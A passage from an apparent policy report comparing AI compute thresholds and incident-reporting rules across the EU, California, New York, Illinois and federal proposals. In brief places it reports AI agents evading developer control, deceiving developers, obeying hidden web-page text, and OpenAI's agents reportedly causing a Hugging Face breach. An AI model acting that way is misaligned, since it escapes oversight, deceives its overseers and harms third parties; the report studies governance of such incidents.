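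California's threshold is also ten times the European one. If the estimate is about right, a developer can now use little more than 10^25 operations to train a model that would once have needed 10^26, and California's rules would not apply to that developer. Lowering the threshold would cover such models, but also older or less efficient ones that are much weaker.

Epoch AI thinks the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was likely higher than for GPT-4.5, since projections put OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $9 billion in 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024. The rules reasonably exclude most experiments, because it is hard to assign a general research project to one model. But this means the reported figure can fall while a company's overall effort grows.

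GPT-5 may also have been a temporary exception. Epoch AI argued that OpenAI was short of time and had not yet learned to apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more compute than either model, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take a large share of the budget. That would restore some of the link between compute and capability, but also make the count depend more on reinforcement learning, where the rules are least specific.

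The European Commission itself calls training compute an imperfect proxy, and the Frontier Model Forum would prefer thresholds based on capabilities once suitable ones exist. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that regulators should use compute only to find models that may be risky, then choose safeguards based on tests and risk assessments. Under this approach, a counting error that brings in a harmless model does less harm, since tests can clear it. A capable model that stays below the threshold is a more serious problem because its developer may never have to send anyone the test results.

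## Who must report compute, and how the rules differ

The European Union appears to be the only major jurisdiction that requires developers to notify an authority when a model passes a compute threshold. The United States had a similar federal requirement for about a year before President Trump repealed it. The American state laws use compute thresholds to decide which companies must file other kinds of reports.

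### The American regime of 2023 to 2025

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. Companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", a general model that could seriously threaten security, had to describe their planned training and how they protected it. They also had to report who held the model's weights and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

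The order set temporary thresholds until the department could write its own:

- 10^26 operations for a model
- 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA
- 10^20 operations a second for a cluster in a single data centre

A cluster at that limit would need about 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. Running at 35 percent of peak, it would perform 10^26 operations in 33 days. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, presumably because such models are smaller and the danger comes from their subject matter.

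The department sent a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developers of such models. In September it proposed regular reporting (Federal Register, 2024). A company that planned a training run above 10^26 operations within the next six months would email the department by the next quarterly deadline, such as 15 April. The department would send back questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The company would then have 14 days to complete an unfinished answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company with no further plans would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

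The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year answering. It promised to keep the answers confidential under the Defense Production Act. The proposal did not expressly ask for a compute figure, although the department could have asked for one in its questions. The proposal's main advantage was that the government could have learned of a large training run up to six months before it began.

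Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The department had not yet finalised its proposed rule, which took its mandate, definitions and thresholds from the order and so had nothing left to implement. The Defense Production Act did not depend on the order, so a president could start similar surveys again without a new law, as long as Congress keeps the relevant parts of the Act in force.

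Trump's own order of June 2026 asks companies to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies, receive them. Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns that this leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part. A classified test of a model's hacking ability determines which models qualify, so a developer cannot tell from its training plans whether the order covers a model, whereas it could with a compute threshold.

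### The rules in force

Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. According to the Act's recitals, developers allocate compute in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. A company that decides on 1 March to start a run of 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP in April should notify the Commission by 15 March.

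The Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, so its developer owes the duties in Article 55, including incident reporting. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

A company that modifies somebody else's model can also have this duty, if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. The company in the earlier example, which downloads a model trained with 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 5 × 10^25 FLOP of its own training, would have to notify the Commission.

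Under California's SB 53, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must report critical safety incidents. If its yearly revenue, together with that of its affiliates, also exceeds $500 million, it is a large frontier developer and has further duties, including submitting the summaries of risks from internal use. New York's registration duty combines the same two thresholds. Illinois's SB 315 follows California's law closely and appears to use the same kind of test.

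None of these states routinely receives the compute figure. New York comes closest, since a company that registers reveals that it has passed 10^26, though not by how much. This makes mistakes hard for the states to find. If a developer wrongly estimates its model at 9 × 10^25, it files nothing, and the state has no document that would show the error.

| Rule | Status | Compute threshold | What follows for the developer | Compute figure sent to an authority |
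|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | Repealed in January 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biology | Reports on training plans, security and tests | Total power of large clusters; for models, only if asked |
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 | Notification, then the duties for systemic risk | Yes |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26, with a revenue test for some duties | Incident reports and, for large developers, risk summaries | No |
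| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 10^26, with a revenue test | Registration, incident reports and risk summaries | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | Apparently as in California | Incident reports, with audits from 2028 | Apparently not |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force | 10^26, with further criteria | Risk management, with results sent to the science ministry | Not as a separate duty |

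### China, South Korea, Japan and the UK

South Korea's rules are closest to those of the American states. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and a decree under it sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. Companies above the threshold must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and send the results to the government. The results might include a compute figure, but the threshold mainly determines which companies have these duties.

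Japan's 2025 AI law relies on cooperation and sets no compute threshold. The UK has no law requiring developers to report training compute, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. China does not use a compute threshold to decide who has legal duties either. Public chatbots there must be registered, and the process focuses on illegal content and training data. The authorities may ask about computing resources then, but they do not publish figures for each model.

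Legislatures in other countries would often have to define general-purpose AI models before they could set a compute threshold for them. Schwab and colleagues found that three-quarters of the binding instruments in their survey do not define general-purpose AI. Adopting a definition from the AI Act might be the easiest solution, and it would also make the results easier to compare.

### One model under each rule

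The model in the earlier example takes 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP for its main training run and 5 × 10^25 for later training, or 1.04 × 10^26 in total. Suppose its developer earns more than $500 million a year and plans to sell the model in Europe.

| Rule | Main run only (5.4 × 10^25) | With later training (1.04 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission | Already notified; keep track of the total |
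| California SB 53 | Not covered | Covered, with the duties of a large developer |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Not covered | Covered, if Illinois matches California |
| South Korea | Below the threshold | Above it, but further criteria apply |
| US executive order of 2023 (repealed) | Not covered | Covered as a dual-use model, if dangerous enough |
| US proposed rule of 2024 (never in force) | Not covered | Unclear |

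The last row is unclear because the department changed the wording. The executive order counted the compute used to train a model, but the proposed rule applied to a "training run" above 10^26 operations. It defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data. If the main run and the later training are separate processes, neither is large enough to report. A developer could then have avoided the rule by dividing its training into stages.

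California's rule is harder to avoid in this way because it also counts compute that a developer intends to use. A developer that planned both stages from the start would be a frontier developer from the first day of the main run. If it decided on the later training only after the main run had finished, California's rules would start to apply to the same model months later.

The cluster rules would not have covered the example either, because the developer's 20,000 chips have a combined peak speed of 2 × 10^19 operations a second, a fifth of the threshold.

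### What developers disclose without a duty

Developers often publish a model card, a document that describes a model's uses, tests and limits. Some developers who release their models' weights also give the training compute. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024. Anyone can check this figure with the formula from the previous section, because Meta also published the model's parameter count (405 billion) and number of training tokens (15.6 trillion). Developers of the leading closed models, whose weights are private, have generally not published compute figures for their 2026 models.

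The EU's regulator can obtain some compute figures that the public doesn't see. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including the compute used for training, and give it to the AI Office on request. Signatories to the code of practice can use its standard form for this. The Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, so the AI Office can ask about many models far below the notification threshold. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

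For everything else, governments and researchers use estimates by outsiders such as Epoch AI. The Commerce Department relied on Epoch AI's research in 2024 when it wrote that its threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Schwab and colleagues used published estimates to decide which jurisdictions host a frontier developer, and placed France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below 10^26. Rough estimates are enough for both purposes. But some of Epoch AI's estimates could be wrong by a factor of three either way, which makes them a poor basis for penalising a company close to the threshold.

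### A common count with different thresholds

The easiest way to align the rules would be for governments to agree on how to count compute and let each choose its own threshold. The executive order, the proposed rule and SB 53 already all count "integer or floating-point operations", and the proposed rule added that a multiplication combined with an addition counts as two operations. If one state counted the pair as one operation, the example model's total would fall from 1.04 × 10^26 to 5.2 × 10^25, and that state's rules would no longer cover it.

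A shared method of calculating compute would also let governments keep their political choices. But it would do little where governments never receive a compute figure, so the American states would have to add a compute field to documents they already collect, such as New York's registration. This would add little work for companies, which must already calculate the figure to know whether the law applies.

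Companies may not push for a common method. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that AI rules, unlike data protection rules, are cheap to follow separately in each market, because the trained model can stay the same and only the documents differ. If that is right, a developer can keep sending a detailed calculation to the EU and nothing to California indefinitely. The mismatch would then mainly affect authorities that want to compare reports.

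### One threshold

A single threshold would be simpler for companies, because they would be covered either everywhere or nowhere. But the EU and the American states would have to agree on a number, and both options have drawbacks. At 10^26, the EU would no longer be notified of the example's main run. According to the estimates Schwab and colleagues used, no company based in the EU had trained a model with that much compute by July 2026, so the rule would apply only to foreign developers. At 10^25, the states would cover more companies and models, including older models that are weaker than newer ones trained with less compute. The revenue test would spare small companies some of the duties.

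Thresholds can also differ for a good reason. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised the state's governor to choose thresholds according to a policy's purpose. A notification costs little to send, so a low threshold makes sense for it, but a legislature might reasonably reserve a yearly audit, which costs much more, for the largest models. A single threshold would be too high for the notification or too low for the audit.

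Bommasani and colleagues also recommended that governments be able to change both the measure and the number. A threshold written into several statutes is hard to update because every legislature has to act or the rules diverge again. The Commission can amend the European threshold without a new law, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

### Reports from cloud providers

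Governments could also ask cloud providers to report their customers' computing use. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American providers to identify foreign customers and report when they used more than 10^26 operations to train a model on a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. Providers would also have had to cut off foreign resellers that did not pass on the same information. The department proposed such a rule in January 2024 but had not finalised it when Trump repealed the order.

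Cloud reports are useful because they do not depend on the developer's honesty. The provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and can use the hardware formula to calculate an upper limit on the compute. It would also notice customers who did not know about the reporting rule or chose to ignore it.

A compute provider does not necessarily know what its chips are being used for. Running a finished model for millions of users can take as many chips as training a new one, and a provider that inspected its customers' work to tell the difference would lose their trust. A customer can also split a project between two providers so that neither sees enough to report. The largest developers increasingly use their own data centres, where there is no separate provider to report them.

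The cluster condition left another gap. The example model would not have met it, even with a total of 1.04 × 10^26, because 20,000 chips are too few. At 35 percent of peak, those chips would need about 172 days to finish training. A customer willing to wait that long could therefore pass the model threshold without its provider having to report anything. Cloud reports would work best as a check on developers' own figures, particularly for foreign companies that American states could not easily inspect.

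### Reports on what the compute is for

Some recent proposals concern a company's whole use of AI or compute, rather than the total for one model. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models*, 2026). *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, recommends that Congress require transparency about how companies manage the risks of automating AI research, along with incident reports and whistleblower protection.

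These proposals respond to a weakness of compute thresholds. If AI systems do more of the research, a company could improve its models quickly without any single training run becoming much larger. Experts disagree about what such automation means, according to a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, on a workshop it held in July 2025. Some see AI's growing role in research as evidence that full automation is coming and might make AI harder to control. Others regard it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. A company may use AI to write most of its code and still rely on people for every important decision, so "the share of research done by AI" would be difficult to use as a trigger for a legal duty. It would be easier to have companies that already meet a compute threshold report on it.

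Lifland (2026) makes a more measurable proposal in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Companies would regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. He wants this mainly as a basis for slowing AI development, since nobody can verify a limit on research without knowing where the compute goes. He states only medium confidence in his arguments. A government not seeking a slowdown could still use the reports, because they would include experiments that a compute count for a single model leaves out.

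*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company's compute use could be tracked. For every task run on its chips, the company would log the chip type, hours used, model and kind of work. Analysts would then adjust for differences in chip speed and separate research that makes models more capable from other work. In one illustration, a company uses 66 percent of its compute for such research when there are no limits and 20 percent under a slowdown.

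Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional checks could still limit the error to about 6 percent. That is their own estimate for a system no company has yet adopted, and it depends partly on where auditors draw the line between kinds of research. For example, a company that improves a model's ability to find software flaws could describe the work as defence or as a new capability.

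The same log could also show how much compute went into a model. It would list the example's main run as 43.2 million chip-hours, which the developer could convert into the 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP it must report to the Commission. If failed runs, synthetic data and reinforcement learning had separate entries, the developer could add up the ones each law counts, and an auditor could check the total against the log. Governments could require companies to keep such a log without first agreeing on a threshold or on whether to slow AI research.

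## Legal devices that let one report satisfy several rules

Common forms and shared counting methods make reports easier to write and compare, but they don't reduce the number a company has to send. For that, a law has to accept something the company has already done for another authority. California and the EU have both put such provisions into their AI laws. By the end of November 2026, the EU's code of practice seems to have been the only one that a developer had used for a real incident.

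### Equivalence under California's SB 53

A report filed elsewhere normally does not satisfy California's reporting rules. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), makes its duties "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law". A developer that has reported an incident in New York or Brussels must therefore still file a separate report in California.

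The law lets Cal OES adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's incident rules. The federal document's standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require any report to California.

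A developer that wants to use a designated document declares its intent to Cal OES. It then complies with California's incident rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and any failure to meet that standard violates California law. The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the designation, which Cal OES must do if the document no longer meets the conditions. Cal OES does not appear to have designated any documents so far.

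Including guidance is unusual. Once a developer declares that it will follow designated guidance, that guidance becomes binding on it in California, even though a federal agency cannot punish a company for ignoring voluntary guidance.

Suppose Congress requires developers to report incidents to a federal agency within 72 hours, Cal OES designates that law, and a developer declares that it will follow it. The developer discovers an incident at 9 a.m. on Monday 10 January 2028. It must report to the federal agency by 9 a.m. on Thursday and does not have to report to Cal OES. If it files on Friday, it breaks both federal and California law. Without the declaration, it would have had until 25 January to report to California.

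In return, the developer avoids writing California's very short report. Few companies would accept a second penalty to save so little work. The offer would be more attractive if California asked for longer reports.

Enforcement is also uncertain. SB 53 allows fines only against large frontier developers, and only for the failures it lists, such as not reporting an incident as the incident section requires. A developer that reports to the federal agency on time but omits a detail the federal standard requires has violated the law, though it is unclear whether the state could fine it.

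California might also stop hearing about incidents. From 2027, Cal OES must publish a yearly summary, which covers only incidents it has reviewed. If every large developer chose the federal route, the summary could be empty in a year with several serious incidents. Ziosi and her co-authors want California to ensure that the government receives sufficient information on serious incidents. Cal OES could guard against this gap by designating a federal rule only after the federal agency agrees to pass on its reports, since designation is optional under the law.

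### Whether the federal Key Practices could qualify

The closest federal document so far is the Key Practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026. SB 53 does not define "guidance document", but the Key Practices probably count as one because the NSA lists them under *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* on its website. Although the National Law Review notes that they are expressly not legal or compliance guidance, SB 53 accepts a document that merely "states" standards. Their purpose also fits, because SB 53 treats a model that evades its developer's control as a source of catastrophic risk.

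They fail on equivalence, because a control incident and a critical safety incident overlap only partly.

| Critical safety incident in SB 53 | Would the Key Practices cover it? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or injury | Only if an agent did it uninstructed. A human thief is outside the definition of a control incident. |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes, if the agent acted on its own. No, if it helped a person build a weapon on request. |
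| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Yes, in most cases |
| Deception of the developer that demonstrates increased catastrophic risk | Yes, if the agent's actions were significant and uninstructed |

The Key Practices are stricter than SB 53 in one respect, since they cover control incidents even when no one is harmed. But that does not make up for the cases they omit. For example, a developer could follow them fully without telling anyone that a terrorist had used its model to make a pathogen.

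The National Law Review's account mentions no deadline for the voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA, while California sets one. Because the agencies give legal reporting duties priority, designating the document would make developers follow a federal text that refers them back to California's rules.

NIST's plans could close some of these gaps. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST will update its main guide to incident response, SP 800-61, and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. That part could cover the pathogen case, but it would be hard to call equivalent without a deadline.

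### Voluntary documents that already count in California

Voluntary standards can also gain legal force in California without a designation. SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework explaining how the company manages catastrophic risk, uses national and international standards, and responds to critical safety incidents. A developer that breaks its own framework faces the same maximum penalty as one that fails to report.

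If a company's framework promises to tell NIST about every control near miss within ten days, California can penalise the company for missing that deadline. But the company can drop the promise at any time, provided it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The promise also adds a report without replacing any other.

SB 53 saves developers work on its public documents. It requires them to publish certain facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date and intended uses, but lets them choose the document. A model card they already planned to publish satisfies the requirement if it includes those facts.

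Cal OES could probably treat incident reports the same way. SB 53 prescribes no form, so Cal OES could accept a copy of the New York report if it contained everything on California's list. The developer would still have to file in both states but could use the same report.

### The EU's sector rule

The AI Act limits overlapping reporting automatically, so providers do not have to declare anything or get an authority's approval first. Under Article 73(9), if the provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU legislation, it needs to report only one kind of serious incident under the Act, a breach of the rules that protect fundamental rights. Article 73(10) sets the same limit for AI systems that are medical devices or safety components of them.

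If the triage tool in Lyon is a medical device, for example, its maker reports the patient's injury under device law, normally within 15 days. The maker might then find that the tool ranks women with abdominal pain below men with the same symptoms. That may be unlawful discrimination, which the maker must report separately under the AI Act. If France has chosen a different authority for such reports, one office learns about the injury and another learns about the bias that may have caused it.

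The rule spares companies most of the duplicate work, but it leaves them with the category that Gomez and colleagues consider too vague for developers to apply in practice. A medical device company no longer has to report deaths twice, but it still has to decide whether a faulty ranking infringes some part of EU equality law.

The other problem is that two laws can both require reports and still cover different events. Banks report major computer failures under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Gomez and colleagues list some of its thresholds:

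- more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients affected
- a duration above 24 hours
- effects in at least two member states
- a financial impact above 100,000 euros

They regard these as a good compromise between the AI Act's vague terms and California's very high numbers.

But DORA's thresholds mainly concern failures of a service. Suppose a bank with two million clients builds its own credit-scoring system, a high-risk use under Annex III. The system never goes down, but for several weeks a data error makes it reject 3,000 people who qualified for loans. The bank loses little money, and the error affects only 0.15 percent of its clients. One rejected applicant cannot refinance a mortgage, loses the house and spends months in hospital with severe depression. Under the AI Act alone, this could be serious harm to health that the system caused indirectly. If DORA counts as equivalent, the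 bank may not have to report the case under either law, unless the rejections were also discriminatory.

The AI Act does not list equivalent laws, and the Commission's guidelines on Article 73 are still a draft, so it is uncertain whether DORA counts as equivalent. The answer may also depend on who built the system. If a software company sold it to the bank, that company is the provider and probably has no DORA duty of its own, so it would have to report the same harm under the AI Act.

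A safer rule would waive the AI Act report only for an incident that the company has actually reported under the other law. The bank would then have to report the case under at least one of the two laws. This rule would be less convenient because companies would have to check each incident, but they would usually do that anyway to find out whether the sector law applied.

### Codes and standards as proof of compliance

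Article 55 of the AI Act lets providers of the most powerful general-purpose models rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission endorsed the code for general-purpose AI in August 2025.

A company that wants to use the code signs it and writes a safety framework. For serious incidents, it promises to look for signs of harm in police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to tell customers and other outsiders how they can report problems. When it finds an incident, it files a first report by the code's deadlines and follows up until it has resolved the problem. It keeps the records for at least five years.

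The signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident commitment. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list.

Signing the code makes dealing with the regulator easier. In its guidelines for general-purpose models, the Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the code and may take their commitments into account when it sets fines. A company that has not signed must show by other means that it complies, and can expect more requests for information. Even if it reported the same incident on the same day as a signatory, it would still have to explain why its procedure was good enough.

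However, the code is not conclusive proof of compliance, since the AI Office is investigating OpenAI, a signatory, over its report on the Hugging Face hack. The code also leaves out steps that would help other developers. According to GovAI, the EU's regime does not require independent investigations of incidents or routine sharing of lessons across the industry.

The Act requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it helps draw up codes. The resulting code is closer to other frameworks on risk management than on incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared American and international frameworks for frontier AI and found that they broadly agree on public safety protocols, risk assessment and mitigation. Incident deadlines vary much more. A company could therefore reuse much of its EU safety framework in California,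 but an incident form that satisfied the OECD would not satisfy the EU code.

Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. This presumption gives companies stronger protection than the code does, because the regulator has to show that the company fell short.

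For incident reporting, the benefit depends on the type of AI. The presumption can cover the duties for general-purpose models, including incident reporting under Article 55, but no harmonised standard seems to exist for them yet. For high-risk systems, it covers technical requirements such as keeping logs, but not the duty to report under Article 73, which is in a different part of the Act. The maker of the triage tool could use a standard to show that its logs were adequate, but not that it was right to leave an incident unreported.

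Standards are still a promising way for international work to enter EU law, because European standards bodies often adopt international standards. A reporting format from a voluntary framework could become an international standard, then a European one, and finally a way to comply with the AI Act. But each step can take years, and incident reporting is changing faster than that.

### Copying a voluntary definition into a statute

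A legislature can also take a definition from a voluntary framework and make it law. It can copy the words, refer to a dated version of the source, or refer to whatever version is current. Lawyers call the last two methods incorporation by reference. If the source changes, the legal definition changes automatically only under the third method.

Suppose Illinois copies the federal definition of a control incident into its law in 2027, and that definition excludes cases where an agent obeys hidden text on a web page. NIST later decides that its statistics should include these cases and changes the federal definition. The federal offices now collect them and Illinois does not, so companies need two legal analyses and the federal and Illinois figures no longer match.

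A law that refers to a dated version of a voluntary framework stays tied to that version even if a better one appears. California's climate law SB 261 works partly this way. Mondaq's *CARB Adopts Initial Climate Disclosure Reporting Regulations* explains that companies may base their climate risk reports on one of several frameworks, including a voluntary task force's June 2017 recommendations.

A reference to the current version keeps the law up to date without a vote. But it lets the agency or private body that maintains the source change companies' legal duties, and courts in some American states have rejected such references because they hand legislative power to someone else. Here, the source is guidance that the federal government can rewrite or withdraw at any time. A state that distrusted a future administration's approach to AI would probably not want its definition to depend on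 that guidance.

It would be better to copy the wording and give a state agency the kind of narrow power to revise it that Arnold and Llerena propose. SB 53 does only part of this. In its yearly review, the Department of Technology must consider international standards and align with federal definitions where that suits the law's purposes. But the review covers only the definitions of frontier models and developers, not the definition of a critical safety incident.

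In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that SB 53 acknowledges it may become outdated but only has the agency report on the problem. ARI wants a federal law to let agencies set formal standards and hold companies to them. Those standards could draw on the best of the industry's voluntary commitments.

### Choosing between the devices

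SB 53 grew out of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Bommasani and colleagues wrote for Governor Newsom in 2025. Their principle was "trust but verify", meaning that companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. Equivalence is hard to reconcile with this principle if the reports go to the federal government and California never sees them.

The California Report also warned that governments would struggle to define adverse events clearly and to find the resources to monitor reports, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Accepting another government's reports eases the resource problem, but the other government then decides what counts as an incident. A state that instead copies a definition keeps control of that decision, but it still needs staff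 who can read the reports.

Bommasani and colleagues also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, such as its number of employees, because these can miss important companies. SB 53's fines depend on revenue. A company that earned $200 million last year and trained a model above 10^26 operations must report its incidents, but the law provides no fine if it fails to, whether it is reporting under the state's rules or a designated federal standard.

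| Device | Work saved | Strictness | Speed of change | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence in SB 53 | One short report per incident | At least California's level | Needs a state regulation first; Cal OES must revoke it if the conditions fail | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| Developer's own framework in SB 53 | None | Whatever the developer promises | Developer can change it at any time | Same as above |
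| Sector rule in Article 73 | Most AI Act reports | That of the sector law, which may cover fewer events | Automatic, but the rule itself changes only through EU legislation | Sector regulator, plus the AI Act for fundamental rights |
| EU code of practice | Effort of proving compliance | Above the Act on cybersecurity breaches | Faster than legislation, if signatories accept the changes | AI Office, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |
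| Harmonised standard | Effort of proving compliance | That of the standard | Slow | Regulator must rebut the presumption |
| Copied definition | One legal analysis, but no report | That of the source on the day of copying | Slow, unless an agency can update it | Same as any other duty in the statute |

The sector rule saves the most work but is also the most likely to let an incident go unreported. The EU code seems the best of these devices for frontier developers, because it can require reports of events the legislature left out, and the regulator can still investigate companies that sign it. It works because the AI Act gives companies a reason to sign. California has no comparable code, so its closest substitute is the frameworks developers write for themselves.

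California could also recognise reports made under rules other than federal ones. Its climate law already accepts company reports prepared under the rules of any national government. Incident reports are more urgent than climate reports, and Cal OES, the state's emergency office, has good reason to want its own copy. But if the developer sent it a copy, Cal OES could accept a report under the EU code for most incidents, at least where the EU's deadline is no later than California's. This would need an amendment, because the present clause covers only federal documents.

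Any change to California's own rules would affect which federal rules it can accept as equivalent. The state released next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight on 18 November, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the legislature also adopts the expert panel's 48-hour deadline, a federal rule that allows 72 hours may no longer be substantially equivalent. In that case, Cal OES could not designate the federal rule and would have to revoke any existing designation.

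## The proposals for one rule in the United States

Congress has passed no law that requires AI developers in general to report incidents, so Cal OES has no such federal rule to accept in place of California's. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's will take effect at the start of 2027. A federal statute could replace the state laws with a single duty, add a federal duty on top of them, or remove them and put nothing in their place. The dispute in Washington is mostly about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, rather than about what a report should contain.

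Removing the state laws without replacing them has been a real possibility. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Preemption without Congress

President Trump then tried to act alone by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband grant programme. Another provision, closer to harmonisation, directed the chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt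 conflicting state laws.

The order did not specify what companies would report or how soon. The FCC does not appear to have adopted a standard by early December 2026. If it did adopt one, a court would probably ask whether it had the power to do so, because a federal agency can displace state law only within the authority Congress has given it, and an AI model is not obviously a communications service.

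The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made a similar claim. In July 2026 it asked for comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, had said the same about the president. No court has settled the question. The FTC's theory looks especially weak for incident reporting, since there is no general federal scheme for AI incidents that a state law could conflict with.

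The administration has had some success anyway. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed requiring large developers to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. The White House wrote to the state Senate's leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). No federal requirement took the place of Colorado's original law or the Utah bill.

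The lawsuits may continue under a new office. The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, and Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that it takes over the work of the AI task force announced in January.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. The bill would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them. The department would report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would also decide which models the rules cover, after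 consulting developers.

This duty would be broader than any state has adopted, because a developer would have to report a dangerous capability before it hurt anyone. Moran's announcement concerns the federal duty. Unless the bill also displaces state law, companies would file the federal report as well as the state ones, and the federal report would add a third deadline between New York's 72 hours and California's 15 days. The bill does not seem to have advanced since June.

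### The FRONTIER Act

The other House proposal began on 4 June as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its most disputed feature is a three-year preemption of state laws, which Roll Call covers in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Twelve days later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption, warning that the technology industry would use it in court to strike down state laws.

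The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The rules on the most powerful models became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI said its agents were behind the Hugging Face breach. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Erin Houchin, another sponsor, called the breach exactly the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

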